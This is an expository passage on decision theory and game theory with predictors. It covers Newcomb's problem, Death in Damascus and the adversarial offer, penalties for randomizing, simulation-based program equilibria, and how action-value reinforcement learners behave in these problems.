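Partial trust helps because it gives Alice a better alternative to full trust than walking out. In thousands of dollars, partial trust earns her 10r − 25(1 − r) = 35r − 25, and full trust earns her 120r − 100. The two are equal when r = 75/85, or about 88.2 percent. If Bob lowers r below this, Alice switches to partial trust and he earns less. Bob therefore stops at 88.2 percent, where Alice earns about $5,900 before paying for the simulation.

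But if Bob always sent this robot, Alice could trust it partially without simulating it and earn the same amount. In equilibrium, he sends it 92 percent of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8 percent. Alice simulates about 31 percent of the time and otherwise trusts partially. Her average payoff is about $3,400 and Bob's is about $17,200. Both would get nothing if she walked out.

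This works only if partial trust offers Alice a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust does. Here she risks $25,000 to gain $10,000 with partial trust, compared with $100,000 to gain $20,000 with full trust. An option that halved all the payoffs of full trust would not help, since she could get the same average by tossing a coin between full trust and walking out. Bob must also value full trust enough not to settle for partial trust with a less cooperative robot. Kovařík and colleagues prove that both sides can benefit when these conditions hold, and find a similar benefit in some games where the players must coordinate as well as trust each other. They also prove that deciding whether this kind of simulation helps is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases, so there is unlikely to be a simple test for games in general.

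### When hiding the exact action helps both sides

More information does not always help Alice. Kovařík and colleagues add a stage in which Bob has to put his profits into an account protected by one of three passwords, which Alice may try to guess. If the account holds x, she gains x + 1 for a correct guess and loses 2(x + 1) for a wrong one. When the robot picks the password uniformly at random, guessing loses her x + 1 on average, so she does not guess.

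If Alice can see the robot's exact action, she can see the password and take the money. Bob therefore nearly always refuses to play when simulation is cheap, which in this game is worse for both than if Alice had walked out. If she sees only probabilities, she learns that each password is equally likely, which doesn't help her, so the benefits of partial trust remain.

Bob could do better still if his robot decided whether to cooperate using a generator whose seed Alice could copy, but drew the password from a hardware generator that she could not copy. Alice could then check whether the robot was going to cooperate without learning the password. They could reach the equilibrium for visible actions, in which she averages $17,600 and he averages $20,000, and both would be better off than under partial trust.

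## Penalizing randomization

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and addressed randomizing in a footnote. If the predictor foresees that the agent will consciously randomize, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. Nozick's examples of randomizing are flipping a coin and letting the choice depend on whether the next object one happens to see is blue.

Under this rule, an agent that one-boxes with probability p gets $1,000,000 if p is exactly 1, and otherwise gets $1,000(1 − p) on average. Always one-boxing is therefore optimal, and any mixture of one-boxing and two-boxing earns less on average than always two-boxing. The coin flipper, who averaged $500,500 under a separate draw, now averages $500.

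The rule has an awkward jump at p = 1. Suppose an agent intends to one-box but has a 0.1 percent chance of pressing the wrong button. If the predictor counts this as randomizing, the agent averages $1, which is less than the coin flipper gets. Under a separate draw it would average $999,001.

### What counts as randomizing

Because of the word "consciously", the rule exempts an agent whose finger slips, but the word also makes the rule hard to apply. If an agent chooses according to whether the next object they see is blue, a predictor who knows what is in the room can foresee the choice. Nozick's rule still penalizes this agent because of how they decide, yet it doesn't penalize a slip of the finger, even though the slip leaves the predictor uncertain.

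The difficulty is worse for programs. A program with a pseudorandom generator randomizes in an obvious sense, even if the predictor has its seed. A language model sampled at a temperature above 0 uses random numbers for every token, even if it one-boxes in all but one run in a million. It is hard to say which of these, if either, resembles a person who decides to toss a coin.

A predictor may well be able to tell whether an agent randomizes, however randomizing is defined. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out that the decision to consult a coin should be as predictable as any other decision, even if nobody can predict how the coin will land. They also imagine a predictor who watches for a coin, or who detects the brain activity of someone reciting "Eeny, meeny, miny, moe".

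### A graded penalty

One way to avoid the jump is to make the penalty depend on how much the agent mixes. Suppose an agent that takes one of two actions with probability q loses Lq(1 − q), where L sets the scale. An agent with a pure policy loses nothing, and one that flips a fair coin loses L/4. At q = 0.999 the loss is about L/1,000, so an agent with a 0.1 percent chance of error loses about 1/250 as much as one that flips a coin.

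Asymmetric Death in Damascus shows how this affects an agent with a good reason to mix. Let q be the probability that the man goes to Aleppo. With a separate draw and no penalty, his expected payoff was 20q − 15q². It is now

20q − 15q² − Lq(1 − q) = (20 − L)q − (15 − L)q².

If L is below 15, this curve peaks at q = (20 − L)/(2(15 − L)). The peak reaches q = 1 when L is 10, and the man should always go to Aleppo if L is 10 or more.

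| L | Best probability of going to Aleppo | Accuracy of Death's prediction | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 56% | 6.67 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 62.5% | 5.63 |
| 8 | 6/7 | 76% | 5.14 |
| 10 or more | 1 | 100% | 5 |

At L = 5 the man's penalty averages 0.94, and he loses another 0.10 by moving away from the mixture that would otherwise be best. At L = 10 he incurs no penalty, but he is still 1.67 worse off than he would be if randomizing were not penalized.

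His expected payoff also equals 5q + (15 − L)q(1 − q). The first term is what he earns when Death has his seed, and 15q(1 − q) is what private randomness adds. A penalty with L = 15 cancels that gain, so every policy earns what it would under a shared seed. A penalty of L has the same effect on his average payoffs as Death copying his random numbers in a fraction L/15 of games. Mixing therefore stops being worthwhile at L = 10, where L/15 equals the two thirds found earlier for partial sharing.

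Death doesn't need to know q to impose this penalty. He can run two copies of the man with separate draws and charge a fine F whenever they choose different cities. This happens with probability 2q(1 − q), so the average fine is 2Fq(1 − q) and L = 2F. A fine of 5 is enough to make always going to Aleppo the best policy.

Death could even use just one copy and compare it with the real man. The man then pays the fine exactly when he escapes. With a fine of 5, escaping is worth 10 − 5 = 5, the same as being caught in Aleppo, so he gains nothing by being unpredictable.

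In Newcomb's problem, a graded penalty is unnecessary if the predictor makes a separate draw from the agent's policy, since always one-boxing is already optimal. The penalty does help if the predictor fills the opaque box whenever the probability p of one-boxing is above 1/2, because without it the agent has no optimal policy. Suppose this predictor also charges $1,000 whenever two copies of the agent disagree. An agent with p between 1/2 and 1 gains an average of 1,000(1 − p) dollars from the clear box and pays an average of 2,000p(1 − p) dollars in fines. The fines are 2p times the gain, and 2p is greater than 1, so the fines exceed the gain and always one-boxing becomes optimal.

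### Requiring unanimous samples

A predictor who can't collect fines can build the penalty into the prediction. In Newcomb's problem he could run four copies with separate draws and fill the opaque box only if all four one-box. The box is then full with probability p⁴, and the agent's expected payoff is

1,000,000p⁴ + 1,000(1 − p).

This curve bends upward throughout, so its highest point is at one end. Its value is $1,000 at p = 0 and $1,000,000 at p = 1, so the optimal policy is to one-box every time.

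Under the majority vote, an agent could two-box occasionally and still find the box full, but here the box is empty if even one copy two-boxes. An agent that one-boxes 99 percent of the time passes this test about 96 percent of the time (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961). On average, its occasional two-boxing gains it only $10 from the clear box and costs it about $39,400 from the other.

| Probability of one-boxing | One separate draw | Four unanimous draws | Nozick's rule, if any p between 0 and 1 counts |
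|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $63,000 | $500 |
| 0.99 | $990,010 | $960,606 | $10 |
| 0.999 | $999,001 | $996,007 | $1 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The unanimity test penalizes small errors far less than Nozick's rule does, but both give the same optimal policy. Detecting small errors reliably would take many more copies. The predictor needs 69 copies to catch the agent that one-boxes 99 percent of the time at least half the time, and 693 for one that one-boxes 99.9 percent of the time.

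A predictor cannot reproduce Nozick's rule exactly by observing a finite number of copies of the agent. An agent that one-boxes with any positive probability might one-box in every copy, and the predictor then cannot distinguish it from an agent that always one-boxes. This is a special case of the theorem by Cooper and colleagues on the responses that a predictor can produce from samples.

### Four samples in the adversarial offer

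In the adversarial offer, the agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes, and the predictor tries to put $3 in the box the agent won't take. Cooper and colleagues describe a version with a unanimity test, in which the predictor runs four copies of the agent. If all four take the same box, he puts the $3 in the other one. If all four decline, he puts the $3 in a box chosen at random. If the copies disagree, he leaves both boxes empty.

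With one copy, the agent did best by taking each box half the time, gaining $0.50 on average. With four copies, this policy loses about $0.81 on average, because the copies all take the same box in only one game in eight, and even then the real agent finds the money only half the time.

Let p now be the probability that the agent takes any box at all. If it divides its choices between the two boxes in the best way, its expected payoff in dollars is

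−p + (3/2)p(1 − p)⁴ + (1/4)p⁵.

The first term is the price of the box, the second comes from games in which all four copies decline, and the third comes from games in which all four take the same box. The payoff peaks at about one cent, near p = 0.046.

At that point all four copies decline 83 percent of the time, so a box that the real agent takes has a 41 percent chance of holding the $3. The box is worth about $1.24 on average, which leaves a profit of 24 cents, but the agent takes a box in only 4.6 percent of games. If it took boxes more often, the copies would disagree more often, and a box would be less likely to hold the $3.

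More copies shrink the profit but don't eliminate it. Against a hundred copies, the agent should take a box about once in 520 games, for an average gain of about a twentieth of a cent. Declining every time becomes optimal only if the predictor is certain to detect mixing.

When the agent takes a box, it should take one of them 79 percent of the time and the other 21 percent. The uneven split makes the four copies more likely to agree on a box, while the real agent still sometimes takes the other one. This adds only about a millionth of a cent, but it matters for the causal reasoner who may be in the predictor's mind. She can endorse the uneven split if she thinks she may be one of the four copies. If she instead imagines that the predictor treats her action as her whole policy, she can't endorse it, because she always prefers the box she is less likely to take.

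### Flagging programs that read private random numbers

Another test is based on what a program reads, regardless of what it does. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study games in which each player submits a program to play for it. Each program receives the others' code and can simulate them before it moves. In one version, the programs share a list of random numbers, and each also has a private list.

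When one program simulates another, it normally receives the other's move. But if the simulated program reads its private list, the simulator receives a special symbol instead, even if the number read had no effect on the move. For example, a program that looks up a private number, multiplies it by zero and then cooperates triggers the same symbol as one that uses the number to randomize its move.

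The simulator can detect reading during a run, so this test is practical even though it sounds crude. It can watch for any instruction that loads or compares the contents of the memory holding the private numbers. A program may pass the list's location to another program without being flagged. A single run can't show whether a move depends on the numbers, because that depends on what the program would have done with different ones. Rice's theorem, a basic result in computer science, rules out any procedure that decides such questions about behavior for every program.

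A program could read a private number, start a long calculation, and use the number to choose its move only if the calculation ends. Anyone who could always tell whether the move depended on the number could also tell whether any given calculation would ever end, which is impossible in general. Reading the number immediately sets the flag, even if the number never affects the move.

The programs that Cooper and colleagues design treat a single game as one round of a long series. Each program counts how many numbers on the shared list come before the first one below some small threshold, and takes this count as the number of rounds already played. It then simulates all the programs in each earlier round, by giving them the list with some of its first entries removed, and responds to their moves. Because the list is shared, all the programs get the same round number. Each simulation is set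 in an earlier round, so the process ends.

These programs can punish a flag just as they punish a bad move. Without the flag, a program could use private numbers to defect only some of the time, and a simulation of it might cooperate in the same games in which the real program defected. With the flag and the shared list, the programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

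Cooper and colleagues use a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces to show what shared randomness adds. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects takes 14, but only the first two defectors in numerical order succeed, and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

Suppose pirate 1 defects three quarters of the time, and the others hire lawyers when they see her defect in simulation. If she uses the shared list to decide when to defect, the others all see her defect in nearly the same games and hire their lawyers together. She then averages about 9.25, less than the 10 she would get by cooperating.

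Without a shared list, each of the other pirates sees a defection at most three quarters of the time, independently of what the other sees and of what pirate 1 actually does. Both therefore hire lawyers in at most 9/16 of games, including some in which she cooperated, and she averages at least 10.75. If they retaliate by defecting instead, she still averages about 10.66, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition about programs finishing their runs, programs that learn about each other only through simulation cannot sustain full cooperation without shared randomness.

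The difficulty disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of separate parts, one for each player's move. Correlation between the moves then doesn't affect the average payoff, as in Newcomb's problem, so it doesn't matter that the punishments are badly coordinated.

Repeated sampling can also make up for the lack of a shared list. In another example, Alice has $3, which she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Bob's program either keeps it all or returns $4. Alice's program simulates Bob's once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. If Bob's program returns $4 with probability r, he earns r(6 − 4r) on average. He does best with r = 3/4, which earns him an average of $2.25 and leaves Alice with an average of $3, the same as if she had kept her money.

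If Alice's program runs two simulations with separate draws and requires both to be fair, Bob earns r²(6 − 4r). This increases with r up to r = 1, where Bob gets $2 and Alice gets $4. The second simulation removes Bob's reason to randomize, and Alice's program doesn't need to inspect what his program reads.

### Is a penalty worth having?

A penalty is attractive mainly because it gives the predictor something definite to predict. If the agent responds by following a pure policy, one simulated run reveals its action, and it is clear what it means for the predictor to be nearly always right. In Newcomb's problem with a separate draw, the agent loses nothing by not mixing, because mixing would not have helped. Nozick's footnote can be read as setting aside a complication that has little to do with the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers. Under his rule, causal decision theory still recommends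 two-boxing, and two-boxing is still ratifiable.

In games like Death in Damascus, however, being unpredictable is the man's only protection. In the original version with a graded penalty, his expected payoff is (20 − L)q(1 − q), so randomizing gains him nothing at L = 20, and above that he does better to choose one city and face certain death. In the asymmetric version, a large penalty replaces the problem of avoiding Death with the much easier one of choosing where to be caught. Watching an agent go to Aleppo would show little about whether it understood the value of being unpredictable, since it might only be avoiding the penalty.

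Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a penalty can also leave an agent with no ratifiable policy. In their version of the adversarial offer with a penalty, the predictor leaves both boxes empty if he expects the agent to randomize. An agent who expects to randomize should therefore expect empty boxes and would rather decline. As in the version without a penalty, an agent who expects to decline would rather take a box, and one who expects to take a particular box would rather take the other.

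A defender of ratifiability could reply that the agent should be able to hide that it is randomizing. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that one might as well deny that predictors of this kind are possible at all. Their answer seems a little too quick, since a program's use of a random number generator may be easier to hide than its usual choice. But anyone who can read the code will see both.

Halpern (2018) proves in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* that a ratifiable policy always exists if two conditions hold. The first is that randomizing carries no penalty of its own, so a mixture's outcome in any given state of the world is just a mixture of its actions' outcomes. The second is that what an agent expects on learning that it is mixing is the average of what it would expect on learning that it was taking each action. A penalty for tossing a coin violates the first condition,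 and Nozick's rule violates the second.

Halpern illustrates the second condition with a red box and a blue box. A predictor puts $1,000 in whichever box he expects the agent not to take, and tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable policy. Now suppose he puts the money in the red box whenever he expects the agent to randomize. An agent who is randomizing would rather take the red box for certain, but an agent certain to take the red box should expect the money in the blue one. No policy is ratifiable, and none is optimal. Taking the red box 99.9 percent of the time earns $999 on average, and 99.99 percent earns $999.90, but taking it every time earns nothing, so the special treatment of randomizers rewards randomizing just a little.

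Penalties cause problems in ordinary games too. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, find that an equilibrium may not exist when players are penalized for computation. In rock-paper-scissors, any penalty for randomizing, however small, rules out an equilibrium. Whatever strategy the opponent uses, some single throw does at least as well as any mixture and avoids the penalty, so neither player will randomize. But if both players make a fixed throw, at least one of them could do better by switching.

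Harper regarded cases in which no act is ratifiable as "genuinely pathological" and was content for causal decision theory to make no recommendation in them. Halpern disagrees that a penalty for randomizing is pathological, because randomizing takes mental effort. This is a good reason to study small penalties that reflect real effort, but a weaker reason to add a large penalty to a problem that had a good solution without it.

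The effect on a causal reasoner also depends on when the predictor applies the penalty. If he empties the boxes in advance because he expects her to toss a coin, she may believe both are already empty and decline to buy, which saves her money. If he removes the $3 only after he sees her toss the coin, tossing it would cause her to pay $1 for an empty box, so she picks a box without tossing. Oesterheld and Conitzer calculate that she then loses 25 cents on average to a predictor who is right only 75 percent of the time.

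## What agents learn when they estimate the value of each action

The agents discussed so far know the rules of the game and reason about them. A reinforcement learner may know nothing about predictors. It plays the same game many times, observes only its own actions and rewards, and more often chooses the actions that have earned high rewards.

An action-value learner keeps one number for each action, its estimate of the average reward that follows. After each game, it moves the estimate for the action it chose part of the way toward the reward it got. If the estimate is 4, the reward is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 4.6. With a learning rate of 1/n on the nth try of an action, the estimate is the average of all the rewards from that action so far. The best-known methods of this kind, Q-learning and SARSA, differ in how they value later situations, so they are the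 same in a problem with only one decision.

An agent has to explore, because if it always took the action with the highest estimate, it might never discover that it was wrong about the others. An epsilon-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise takes another action at random. A softmax agent gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its estimate divided by a temperature, the same rule that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities. If there are two actions and one's estimate is higher by 1, a softmax agent takes that action 73 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 99.995 percent of the time at temperature 0.1. Both kinds of agent usually explore less as they learn, by lowering ε or the temperature.

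### What such an agent can settle on

The 2021 paper by Bell and colleagues, the source of several examples above, is the founding analysis of these learners in problems with predictors. In its model, rewards can depend on the agent's action probabilities as well as on the action it takes. The agent's estimates can't represent this dependence on its probabilities, because it keeps only one number per action.

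Their main theorem has two conditions. First, in the long run, the agent must almost always take an action whose estimate is the highest or very close to the highest. Second, if the agent's policy approaches some fixed policy, its estimates must approach the true average rewards under that policy. If both conditions hold, any policy that the agent converges to is ratifiable.

To prove this, suppose the agent converges to a policy under which some action is worth less than another. Since the estimates approach the true values, the worse action's estimate eventually stays below the better one's by at least half the true difference. From then on the agent takes the worse action less and less often, so its probability in the final policy is zero.

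Bell and colleagues prove that the standard methods meet the second condition if the payoffs change continuously with the policy, the agent keeps trying every action, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed, such as 1/n. If the agent stops exploring, they can prove only that the actions it still takes are equally good. Every pure policy, including one-boxing, passes this weaker test because it takes only one action. For example, an agent that finds a million dollars the first time it one-boxes, and never tries anything else, will keep one-boxing.

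Some optimal policies fail even the weaker test. In one example, the first action always gives a reward 1 higher than the second, but both rewards fall steeply as the agent's probability of taking the first action moves away from 1/2. The optimal probability is 0.505. An action-value learner can't stay at that probability, because it keeps estimating a higher value for the first action.

### Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem

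If the predictor uses a separate draw, or any other rule that fills the box with probability p, one-boxing pays $1,000,000p on average and two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The averages are $900,000 and $901,000 at p = 0.9, and $100,000 and $101,000 at p = 0.1. Two-boxing has the higher average under every policy, so an exploring agent can converge only to always two-boxing.

The path there is easiest to follow for an agent that holds its policy fixed until both estimates are accurate, shifts slightly toward the action with the higher estimate, and then restarts the estimates. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.8 costs it $99,900 a game on average. Both estimates fall by $100,000, but the estimate for two-boxing is still $1,000 higher, so the agent lowers p again without ever comparing its earnings at the two values of p.

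A self-driving car would make the same mistake if it compared the days it drove carefully with the days it drove aggressively, because the comparison leaves out how each style affects the reputation of cars of that type.

The other ways of responding to the agent's probabilities don't help. Whether the predictor uses a majority vote, a cutoff or four unanimous copies, the opaque box is full with some probability F(p), so one-boxing averages $1,000,000F(p) and two-boxing averages $1,000 more. If exploration counts as randomizing, Nozick's penalty helps least, because an agent that explores always finds the opaque box empty and never learns that it could contain $1,000,000.

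Learning can also take a very long time. At p = 1/2, an agent needs about a million games before the typical error in the difference between its two averages falls to $1,000. In the version by Bell and colleagues, where the boxes hold 10 and 5, the typical error falls to a fifth of the difference after 50 tries of each action.

### Agents that never settle

The theorem says what an agent can converge to, which leaves open whether it converges at all. Consider an epsilon-greedy agent that explores in 10 percent of games and keeps plain averages of all its past rewards. With boxes worth 10 and 5, the actions are worth:

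| Current favorite | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing (p = 0.9) | 9 | 14 |
| Two-boxing (p = 0.1) | 1 | 6 |

Two-boxing is better by 5 in each row, but the agent's averages mix the rows. Most of its one-boxing happens while one-boxing is the favorite and the box is usually full. Most of its two-boxing may happen while two-boxing is the favorite and the box is usually empty. If x is the share of past games in which one-boxing was the favorite, the average reward is (0.1 + 8x)/(0.1 + 0.8x) for one-boxing and (5.4 − 4x)/(0.9 − 0.8x) for two-boxing. These are equal when x is about 0.17 or 0.83, and one-boxing has the higher average when x is between those values.

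If x starts below 0.17, the agent settles on two-boxing and earns 5.5 on average. If x starts higher, it moves to 0.83 and stays nearby. Whenever the agent has favored one-boxing for a while, its occasional two-boxing pays so well that two-boxing becomes the favorite. The predictor responds, two-boxing starts to pay badly, and the agent switches back. The agent one-boxes in about 76 percent of games and earns 8.8 on average. This calculation ignores chance fluctuations in the averages. By the same calculation with the standard dollar amounts, one-boxing is the favorite in all but about one game in 7,000.

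This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent's policy never converges. Bell and colleagues also prove results about how often an agent takes each action when its exploration fades but its policy may keep changing. If these frequencies converge, every action whose limiting frequency is above zero must give the same average reward when the agent always takes it. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing and always two-boxing give different average rewards, so only one action can have a limiting frequency above zero. The results allow that action to be one-boxing.

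Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that an agent that repeats whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems ends up following evidential decision theory. Whether this conflicts with learning to two-box depends on which experiences the agent compares. If its policy has stayed the same, the action it drew is no evidence about a separately drawn prediction, so two-boxing looks $1,000 better. If it pools experiences from times when it had different policies, its past one-boxing is correlated with full boxes.

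### Learning to avoid Death

In the Damascus problem, the only ratifiable policy is a fair coin toss, which is also optimal. An epsilon-greedy agent with fading exploration can't converge to it, because the agent always has a favorite action that it takes nearly every time. Since no other policy is ratifiable, Bell and colleagues conclude that such an agent never converges. While it favors Damascus, its rare trips to Aleppo earn a reward of 10, so it switches to Aleppo. Death follows, and Damascus starts to look better.

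Over many games this agent visits each city about half the time, as a coin tosser would. But Death responds to the agent's current probabilities, so with 10 percent exploration the agent earns 1.8 on average, compared with 5 for the coin tosser.

Bell and colleagues ran their experiments on softmax agents in the asymmetric version, where being caught in Aleppo is worth 5. In this version, the ratifiable and optimal policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which is easy to distinguish from the even odds of an agent that has learned nothing. They set the temperature in game n to n^(−α), so a larger α means faster cooling. After 5,000 games the temperature is about 0.078 for α = 0.3, 0.014 for α = 0.5 and 0.0002 for α = 1.

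They counted a run as successful if the agent's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 games. This cutoff separates the ratifiable mixture, under which going to Aleppo is worth 6.67, from always going to Aleppo, which makes it worth only 5. They did 20,000 runs at each value of α, in steps of 0.025. The agents reliably reached the mixture when cooling was slow enough. The success rate had a kink at α = 0.5, which remained when they checked it with 510,000 runs at each step of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55.

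A softmax agent can keep mixing between actions at a low temperature if its estimates of their values are nearly equal. At a temperature of 0.078, it chooses Aleppo with the 2/3 probability if its estimate for Aleppo is 0.054 higher than its estimate for the other city. At 0.0002, a difference of 0.001 makes it about 150 times as likely to choose the city with the higher estimate, so a few lucky rewards early on can end its exploration. The random error in an average shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5), and the temperature shrinks at the same rate when α = 0.5. This may explain the kink, though the paper doesn't explain it. The convergence is an experimental finding, not a theorem.

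An epsilon-greedy agent earns less than the best mixture in this version too. By the same calculation as for Newcomb's problem, an agent with 10 percent exploration favors Aleppo in about 92 percent of games and earns about 5.5, compared with 6.67 for the best mixture. An exploration rate fixed at 1/3 would happen to be ideal, because an agent that favored Aleppo would then go there exactly 2/3 of the time.

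### Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors

Softmax agents can also fail to settle, however slowly their temperature falls. Bell and colleagues built a three-action game, the Repellor Problem, to show this. Its only ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time. Near that policy, an action's reward rises with its own probability about five times as fast as with the probability of the next action. An action that becomes slightly more likely by chance therefore becomes more rewarding, and the agent moves further from the even mixture. They prove that, under mild conditions, the agent's policy almost surely never converges.

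They also give experiments and a conjecture for a more natural game, in which an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who throws each move with the same probability as the agent does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Five agents used softmax, with a temperature of 1/log t in game t, and five were epsilon-greedy, with ε = 0.01. All ten estimated the value of each throw as the plain average of its past rewards. The softmax agents did not appear to settle. The epsilon-greedy agents cycled between the three throws, and each cycle took longer than the last.

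The agent cycles because its opponent favors the same throw it does. While both mostly throw rock, the agent wins when it explores by throwing paper. Once paper is the favorite, scissors wins, and then rock again. As the history grows, each game changes the averages less, so the cycles get longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but could not prove, that slow-cooling softmax agents never converge in this game, and that for epsilon-greedy agents even the share of games spent on each throw never converges.

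The agents do better here by failing to converge. The only ratifiable policy is to throw each move a third of the time, which is worth (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3, the lowest payoff of any policy. Always throwing rock is worth 0, since the opponent does the same and every game is a draw. The cycling agents throw one move 99 percent of the time, so they earn about −0.09 a game.

### Learning under a shared seed

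A shared seed reverses the result in Newcomb's problem. The agent's random number generator determines when it explores, so a copy with the same random numbers explores in the same games, and the prediction is correct even when the agent explores. Whatever the agent's policy, its estimates become $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so it learns to one-box.

Bell and colleagues observe that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the usual guarantees for action-value learning apply, and the agent learns the optimal policy in the other problems as well. In the asymmetric Damascus problem, it learns to value Aleppo at 5 and Damascus at 0, so it always goes to Aleppo. In the adversarial offer, taking either box loses $1 and declining costs nothing, so the agent learns to decline, unlike a causal reasoner.

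*An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) presents an earlier model with a similar structure. Its predictors face two types of players. Some take their own predictability into account and one-box, while others ignore it and two-box. The predictors see each player's type, and each type always makes the same choice, so the prediction always matches the choice, as it does under a shared seed. Bell and colleagues note that in such models, where success depends on the type or policy rather than on single actions, learning usually favors whatever evidential decision theory recommends.

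The agent learns to one-box even if the copy rarely has its random numbers. Let m again be the fraction of games in which the copy has them. On average, one-boxing gains $1,000,000m from those games and loses the $1,000 in the clear box, so the agent learns to one-box if m is above 0.001. For a language model's 300-token answer, m was about 0.002 in the worst case considered earlier. One-boxing would still be ahead by about $1,300 a game, although the agent would need hundreds of thousands of games to detect the difference.

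Against Death, partial sharing leads the learner away from the optimal policy. In the asymmetric version with m = 1/2, the best policy is to go to Aleppo 5/6 of the time. An agent with that policy finds that Aleppo is worth 5.42 and Damascus only 4.17, so it goes to Aleppo more often until it always does, and then it earns 5 instead of 5.21. Its estimates don't account for the fact that going to Aleppo more often also makes Death wait there more often in the games without sharing.

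### Exploration outside the simulated program

All this assumes that the copy explores when the agent does. But in training, the agent's program often outputs an action that the software around it sometimes replaces with another. A predictor who copies only the program will foresee the original action but not the replacement.

Suppose the program always one-boxes and the software occasionally makes it two-box. The copy one-boxed, so the box is full and the exploratory action earns $1,001,000. The agent then estimates that two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, so it cannot settle on one-boxing. If the program always two-boxes, the box is always empty. One-boxing during exploration earns nothing, while two-boxing earns $1,000, so the program has no reason to change. The agent is in the same position as under a separate draw, even though the predictor has its seed and foresees every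 choice the program makes.

A little exploration inside the program fixes this. Suppose the program chooses to two-box in 5 percent of games by its own random draw, and the software independently reverses its choice in 5 percent of games. Half of all two-boxings are the program's own choice and earn $1,000, while the other half are reversals by the software and earn $1,001,000. Two-boxing averages $501,000 and one-boxing about $997,000. If the software keeps reversing 5 percent of choices, one-boxing averages more as long as the program itself chooses to two-box more than about once in 19,000 games. But if the program gradually stops exploring while the software continues, its rate will eventually fall below that threshold and two-boxing will average more.

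Anyone who reports that a learner one-boxed or two-boxed against a simulating predictor should therefore say which part of the system did the exploring.

### What a fine for mismatches teaches

If a predictor can't share the agent's seed, he can still use a fine to make one-boxing pay in the agent's own estimates. Suppose he uses one separate draw and charges the agent F dollars whenever its action differs from the copy's. Then, on average,

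- one-boxing earns 1,000,000p − F(1 − p), and
- two-boxing earns 1,000,000p + 1,000 − Fp.

One-boxing is better by F(2p − 1) − 1,000, which is positive when p is above 1/2 + 500/F. For an agent that always one-boxes, this is true for any fine above $1,000. Two-boxing would gain it $1,000 from the clear box but cost it the fine, so the agent keeps one-boxing.

Two-boxing sustains itself too. An agent that always two-boxes and tries one-boxing finds an empty box and pays the fine as well. Which policy it learns depends on where it starts:

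| Fine | The agent moves toward one-boxing if p is above |
|---|---|
| $1,000 or less | Never |
| $1,250 | 0.9 |
| $2,000 | 0.75 |
| $10,000 | 0.55 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.5005 |

The dividing line is always above 1/2, so an agent that starts with even odds and accurate estimates learns to two-box however large the fine is. The fine leads an agent to one-box only if the agent already leans that way. Exploration makes one-boxing harder to learn, because an agent that explores in 10 percent of games never has p above 0.9 and so needs a fine of more than $1,250.

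Always one-boxing was already optimal without the fine, so all the fine changes is whether an action-value learner can stay there.

In the asymmetric Damascus problem, the same kind of fine can do harm. Let q be the probability of going to Aleppo. With a fine of F, an escape is worth 10 − F, so going to Aleppo is worth 5q + (10 − F)(1 − q) and staying in Damascus is worth (10 − F)q. For fines below 5, these values are equal only at the optimal mixture, and the learner moves toward it from either side. For fines between 5 and 10, the learner learns to go to Aleppo every time, which is also optimal.

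When the fine is above 10, staying in Damascus also sustains itself. Suppose the fine is 12 and a man always stays. Death finds him every time, so he earns 0. If he tries Aleppo once, he escapes, but an escape is now worth −2. He therefore learns to stay in Damascus and die, although he would earn 5 by always going to Aleppo and being caught there. At this fine, he learns to stay if he goes to Aleppo less than 2/9 of the time, and this threshold approaches 1/2 as the fine grows.

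A man who starts with even odds escapes the trap, since Aleppo is then worth 2.5 more than Damascus whatever the fine. An epsilon-greedy agent is at greater risk because it favors one city from the start. If its first few rewards happen to favor Damascus, and it explores in 10 percent of games, a fine of 12 will keep it choosing Damascus. The trap does not arise with a shared seed, because Aleppo is then worth 5 and Damascus 0 regardless of what the man has done before.

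### Retraining on the last policy's results

Engineers often train a system in rounds. They deploy a policy, collect data on how the world responds, find the best policy for a world that responds that way, and deploy that one. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies this procedure when the deployed policy changes the rewards or what follows each action. It calls a policy performatively stable if it is the best policy for the world that results from deploying it. In a problem with one choice, this is the same as a ratifiable policy.

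In Newcomb's problem, retraining reaches two-boxing after one round, since two-boxing is best whatever the previous policy was. In the asymmetric Damascus problem, retraining never settles. If Death expects the man to be in Damascus, the man's best response is to go to Aleppo, but in the next round Death expects him there.

The paper proves that repeated retraining converges if the world responds smoothly and the training objective includes a suitable extra term, called a regularizer. One common regularizer is a bonus for randomness. With a bonus of strength λ, the best response to Death's last policy is a softmax choice at temperature λ. If λ is 5, retraining converges to a policy that goes to Aleppo 57 percent of the time and earns 6.53 before the bonus, close to the best possible 6.67. If λ is 3, the policy shifts too far in response to each change and eventually alternates between going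 to Aleppo about 25 percent and about 89 percent of the time, earning about 5 on average.

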